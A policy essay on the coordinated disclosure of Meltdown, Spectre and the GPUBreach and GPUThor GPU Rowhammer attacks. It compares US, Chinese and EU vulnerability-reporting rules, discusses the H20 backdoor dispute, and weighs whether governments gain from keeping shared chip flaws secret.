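IBM may have been an exception. Thune said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before the flaws became public, according to MeriTalk (2018). MeriTalk also says that Arm gave the government advance notice, but Kim's written testimony contradicts this. Arm's early warning concerned Variant 4, a related flaw that became public in May 2018.

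Smaller cloud companies also learned late. Microsoft, Google and Amazon said soon after the leak that their cloud customers were largely protected, while DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January. Bryan Cantrill, the chief technology officer of the cloud company Joyent, complained that others had been given "a six-month head start".

### Did the Chinese government know?

Good evidence suggests that Chinese companies knew about the flaws before the US government's main cybersecurity agencies did. Lenovo confirmed its early work on them, and Thune's statement about Huawei came from the committee's own inquiry.

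It is less certain whether the Chinese government knew. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee who runs a security company, called it a "near certainty" because Chinese authorities routinely monitor such communications. Defense One's *China Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs Before the US* (2018) reports that witnesses at a Senate hearing thought the companies had probably passed the information to the government. Alibaba called the suggestion that it might have shared the information "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo said that a nondisclosure agreement protected Intel's information.

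These claims are plausible, but no published document or named witness shows that the information reached Beijing. The security researchers who raised the concern with the Wall Street Journal also said there was no evidence that anyone had misused the information.

An expert told Communications of the ACM that "we have no idea" whether the NSA or any other country's government had exploited the vulnerabilities.

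### How the secret came out

The companies had planned to disclose the flaws on 9 January, but work on the fixes revealed them early. Manion says public information started to appear in November 2017. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that outside experts noticed operating-system developers preparing patches for what looked like a critical processor flaw. The Register, a British news site, published a story on 2 January, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day.

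This supports one step of the argument against secrecy. A government could not have had Linux or Windows patched against Meltdown without giving other countries' experts the same clues.

The early release also caused harm. Manion lists updates that made computers crash, prevented some AMD machines from starting, or stopped antivirus programs from working. One early Windows patch for Meltdown let any user read the kernel's memory and take full control of the machine, which was worse than the original flaw. The Department of Homeland Security's response team had no time to prepare and at first linked to advice that only replacing the processor would fully remove the flaws.

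### Intel's explanations and the reaction in Congress

Intel gave two explanations for not telling the US government about Meltdown and Spectre. In January 2018, a spokesman said Intel had planned to tell it, but the news came out too early. In a letter to Congress the following month, Intel said it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. The letter also said Intel had informed only companies that could help it protect users, as Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities* reports.

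Both reasons could be true if Intel had planned to brief officials only in the last few days. But neither explains why officials had to wait more than six months when Lenovo didn't. Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry* says that Google left it to the chipmakers to decide whether to inform governments. Google, which found the flaws first, and the companies that had to fix them could therefore each regard informing governments as someone else's decision or as unnecessary.

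At a Senate hearing in July 2018, Senator Bill Nelson called the failure to notify the government "baffling and also inexcusable". He told Bay News 9 (2018) that it was unacceptable for Intel's customers, including Chinese ones, to know before the government. Thune said Intel should have been at the hearing, but it had declined to testify.

Manion was less critical and called the process "reasonably successful", because competing companies had cooperated and major providers had protected many users at once. He thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing leaks and should have told more manufacturers and the US government. He also thought it was impractical to keep information from foreign governments when the companies that must fix a flaw are in many countries.

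The companies told Congress that they also worried about fairness. If Intel informs the US government early, other governments can reasonably ask for the same treatment. Microsoft has a programme that notifies qualified governments of flaws, but only five days before publication. Because Meltdown and Spectre were disclosed six days ahead of schedule, even governments in that programme would have been notified only after the flaws were public.

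Manion doubted that one worldwide coordinator could handle every case. He suggested a more formal network of national response teams that agree to keep details of flaws confidential and use them only for defence. Companies might still hesitate to report flaws to such a network, because governments also regulate them and sometimes spy on their customers.

The practice did change for the United States. According to Thune, several companies told the government about new variants of the flaws more than a month before publication. Arm flew its chief architect from Britain to Washington to brief officials. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), lawmakers also pressed the CERT Coordination Center for better procedures, but they did not ask how other countries' governments should learn of flaws.

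### GPUBreach and GPUThor

The two Rowhammer attacks on GPUs from the University of Toronto had simpler disclosures, because a single company makes the affected cards:

| | Meltdown and Spectre | GPUBreach | GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers told the manufacturer | 1 June 2017 | 11 November 2025 | 29 April 2026 |
| Full details became public | 3 January 2018 | April 2026 | 25 August 2026 |
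| Time between | 216 days | About 5 months | 118 days |
| Cloud companies reported to have had early notice | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |

In response to GPUBreach, NVIDIA said it might update its existing notice about Rowhammer. Google paid the researchers $600. The German news site heise compares this with the $43,000 that Google sometimes pays for a serious flaw in its Chrome browser, and concludes that Google didn't consider GPUBreach very dangerous. Another possible reason for the small payment is that the researchers had shown a complete attack on only one workstation card, which may be rare in Google's data centres.

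NVIDIA asked the GPUThor researchers to wait until 25 August to publish. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) dates NVIDIA's notice to 21 August, four days before the paper. The researchers planned to keep the attack code private until 15 November to give operators more time.

This extra time helps only operators who can use it. The Next Web reports that there is no patch, so operators have to rely on partial defences such as ECC and the IOMMU.

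### Which cloud companies had a warning

In the GPUThor paper, Lin and colleagues say they informed "major cloud vendors" and name three, all American. The GPUBreach paper names the same three. It also cites Alibaba's instructions for sharing GPUs between customers, so the researchers knew that a Chinese cloud offered the kind of service their attack threatens.

NVIDIA may have warned other customers itself, and the papers may not list everyone who was warned, so we can't conclude that the researchers deliberately left out Chinese companies. Western companies may have been left out too. To protect customers, Lin and colleagues withheld the names of the two cloud companies that rented out vulnerable cards with ECC off. They also don't say whether these companies were warned, although the companies needed a warning more than most.

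In 2017, large companies in both the United States and China received early notice, but many smaller ones did not. The companies known to have received it in 2026 were fewer and all American. If no others did, operators outside the United States had only the four days between NVIDIA's notice and the paper's publication to prepare.

### Funding from an intelligence agency

Both Toronto projects had a grant from a joint programme of Canada's science funding council and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE). The CSE, Canada's signals-intelligence agency, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect Canadian government networks, so it has both offensive and defensive reasons to be interested in GPU flaws.

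The grant doesn't show that the CSE knew about the attacks early or used them. The researchers reported the attacks to the manufacturer, published their methods and said that their work doesn't represent the agency's views. An agency that wanted to keep such flaws for itself would have little reason to pay university researchers who publish.

The 2018 case also suggests that funding research gives a government less early knowledge of flaws than one might expect. DARPA, the US military's research agency, partly funded the Meltdown and Spectre researchers, yet the Department of Homeland Security learned about the flaws from the news.

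### What governments require

Governments have different rules for flaws that aren't yet public. The American rules apply to the government itself, while the Chinese and European ones apply mainly to manufacturers:

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Vulnerabilities Equities Process, published in 2017 | Regulations on network product vulnerabilities, 2021 | Cyber Resilience Act, 2024 |
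| Who must act | Government agencies that learn of a flaw | Companies that supply hardware and software | Manufacturers that sell products in the EU |
| Which flaws | Flaws that are new and not public | Flaws in the company's products | Flaws that attackers are already exploiting |
| Who receives the report | An interagency board, which decides whether to tell the manufacturer | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
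| First deadline | No fixed public deadline for a decision | Two days | 24 hours |

In the US process, a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies decides whether to tell the manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret for use in spying, military operations or police work. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. It considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage it could do. These questions also come up in the argument about shared chips, but the board's individual decisions are mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell how much weight it gives them.

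The White House published these rules in November 2017, while the chip companies were still keeping Meltdown and Spectre secret. The process covers only flaws the government knows about, so it couldn't have helped. According to Techdirt's *NSA Denies Prior Knowledge Of Meltdown, Spectre Exploits*, Joyce said the government would never put a company like Intel at such risk to keep a flaw open. But the NSA often uses flaws to break into computers, according to the same article, so his assurance is hard to accept as a general rule.

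In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool for attacking Windows that experts widely attribute to the NSA. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used the tool to spread through about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it. A hardware flaw without a complete patch could leave even organisations that install updates promptly exposed.

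China's rules encourage companies to fix flaws, but they also give the government knowledge of flaws that companies might otherwise keep to themselves, often before those flaws are patched. The rules also prohibit anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's manufacturer. Whether China's intelligence services use the reported flaws for attacks is disputed.

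If the 2017 disclosure happened today, Lenovo would probably have to report the flaws to the ministry within two days, because they affected the computers it sold. Williams's claim that Beijing knew rested on surveillance he couldn't prove, but under the 2021 rules Intel would have to expect the Chinese government to learn of any flaw it shared with a Chinese manufacturer. This gives Western companies a reason to delay warning Chinese customers, which leaves those customers' machines exposed for longer.

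The European reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026. They cover foreign companies such as NVIDIA if they sell in the EU, but companies only have to report a flaw once attackers are exploiting it. Without evidence of exploitation, Meltdown, Spectre and GPUThor would not have required a report during the months they were kept secret. Limiting the duty this way avoids creating a European database of every unpatched flaw, which would be a valuable target for spies.

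### The H20 dispute

Meltdown, Spectre and the Rowhammer attacks exploit design mistakes or physical weaknesses that anyone who finds them can use. A backdoor is different because someone builds it in deliberately to get secret access, and may protect it with a key only they have.

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in advanced chips. It also said that, according to American experts, NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The agency published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

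NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post the following week, its chief security officer argued that hackers could exploit any such function, so adding one would endanger all users. This applies the worldwide-security argument to deliberate flaws. NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to make this argument, since it wanted to keep selling in China.

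Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. NVIDIA keeps much of its firmware secret and leaves many control registers undocumented on the H100, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20. Undocumented registers are normal in complex chips and aren't evidence of a backdoor, but they make it hard for NVIDIA to prove there isn't one.

The timing also suggests that politics played a part. The United States had allowed H20 sales to resume only weeks earlier, and China was encouraging its companies to buy domestic chips. Rowhammer, an accidental weakness, received less political attention. NVIDIA's notice about it, published the same month, listed Hopper as possibly affected, although nobody has shown that the attack works on the HBM that the H20 uses.

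### Countries don't face the same risk

The argument against secrecy rests on the premise that a shared flaw endangers both sides, but it may endanger one more than the other. A country with better researchers can exploit a flaw sooner, and one whose operators patch quickly is exposed for less time. In 2018, companies with early notice could protect their customers within days while others were still testing fixes. A government could therefore gain from a shared flaw if its own operators patched much faster than its rival's.

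Publication narrows the skill gap between attackers, because they can all start from the same method. Even before publication, the gap may be smaller than governments think. Small university teams found Meltdown and developed the GPU attacks with equipment that other researchers can buy or rent. But exploiting such a flaw against a well-guarded data centre also takes agents and money that only some states have.

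Export controls are a stronger objection, because they are splitting the supply of AI chips. Huawei and other Chinese companies make their own accelerators, which American AI companies hardly use. If the NSA found a flaw that only Huawei's chips have, it could keep it secret without exposing American models. China could do the same with a flaw in an NVIDIA chip that its companies can't buy.

The separation isn't complete. The H20 has the same basic design as chips sold in the United States, so a flaw in Hopper's design or firmware could affect both countries. Some banned chips may also have reached Chinese companies. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure to Close AI Chip*, which attacks the administration, two Democratic senators said that out-of-date export rules may have let the most advanced American AI chips go to companies headquartered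 in China.

Host processors and memory also remain more widely shared than accelerators. A server with Chinese accelerators may still use Intel or AMD processors, and Rowhammer has worked on memory from several manufacturers. The argument that one flaw reaches every country is therefore becoming weaker for accelerators, but it still applies to much of the server around them.

A government may also expect to defend itself before its rival learns anything. For example, it could order its agencies to stop sharing machines, without saying why. It could also warn a few important companies in confidence. Manion knew of no leak caused by the US government's response teams, and of only a few in 30 years caused by organisations his own centre had notified.

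Whether operators can protect against a flaw without revealing it depends on the defence it needs. For GPUThor, an operator can reduce the risk by changing settings and keeping other customers off its cards, and outsiders might not notice. Meltdown required changes to every major operating system, and those changes revealed the flaw. The argument against hiding a flaw is therefore strongest when protection needs a public patch or new hardware.

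A country whose companies have trained the most valuable models risks more from a shared flaw than a rival with less to steal. The United States has most of the leading AI developers, so keeping a flaw in NVIDIA's chips secret to spy on others would be especially risky for it.
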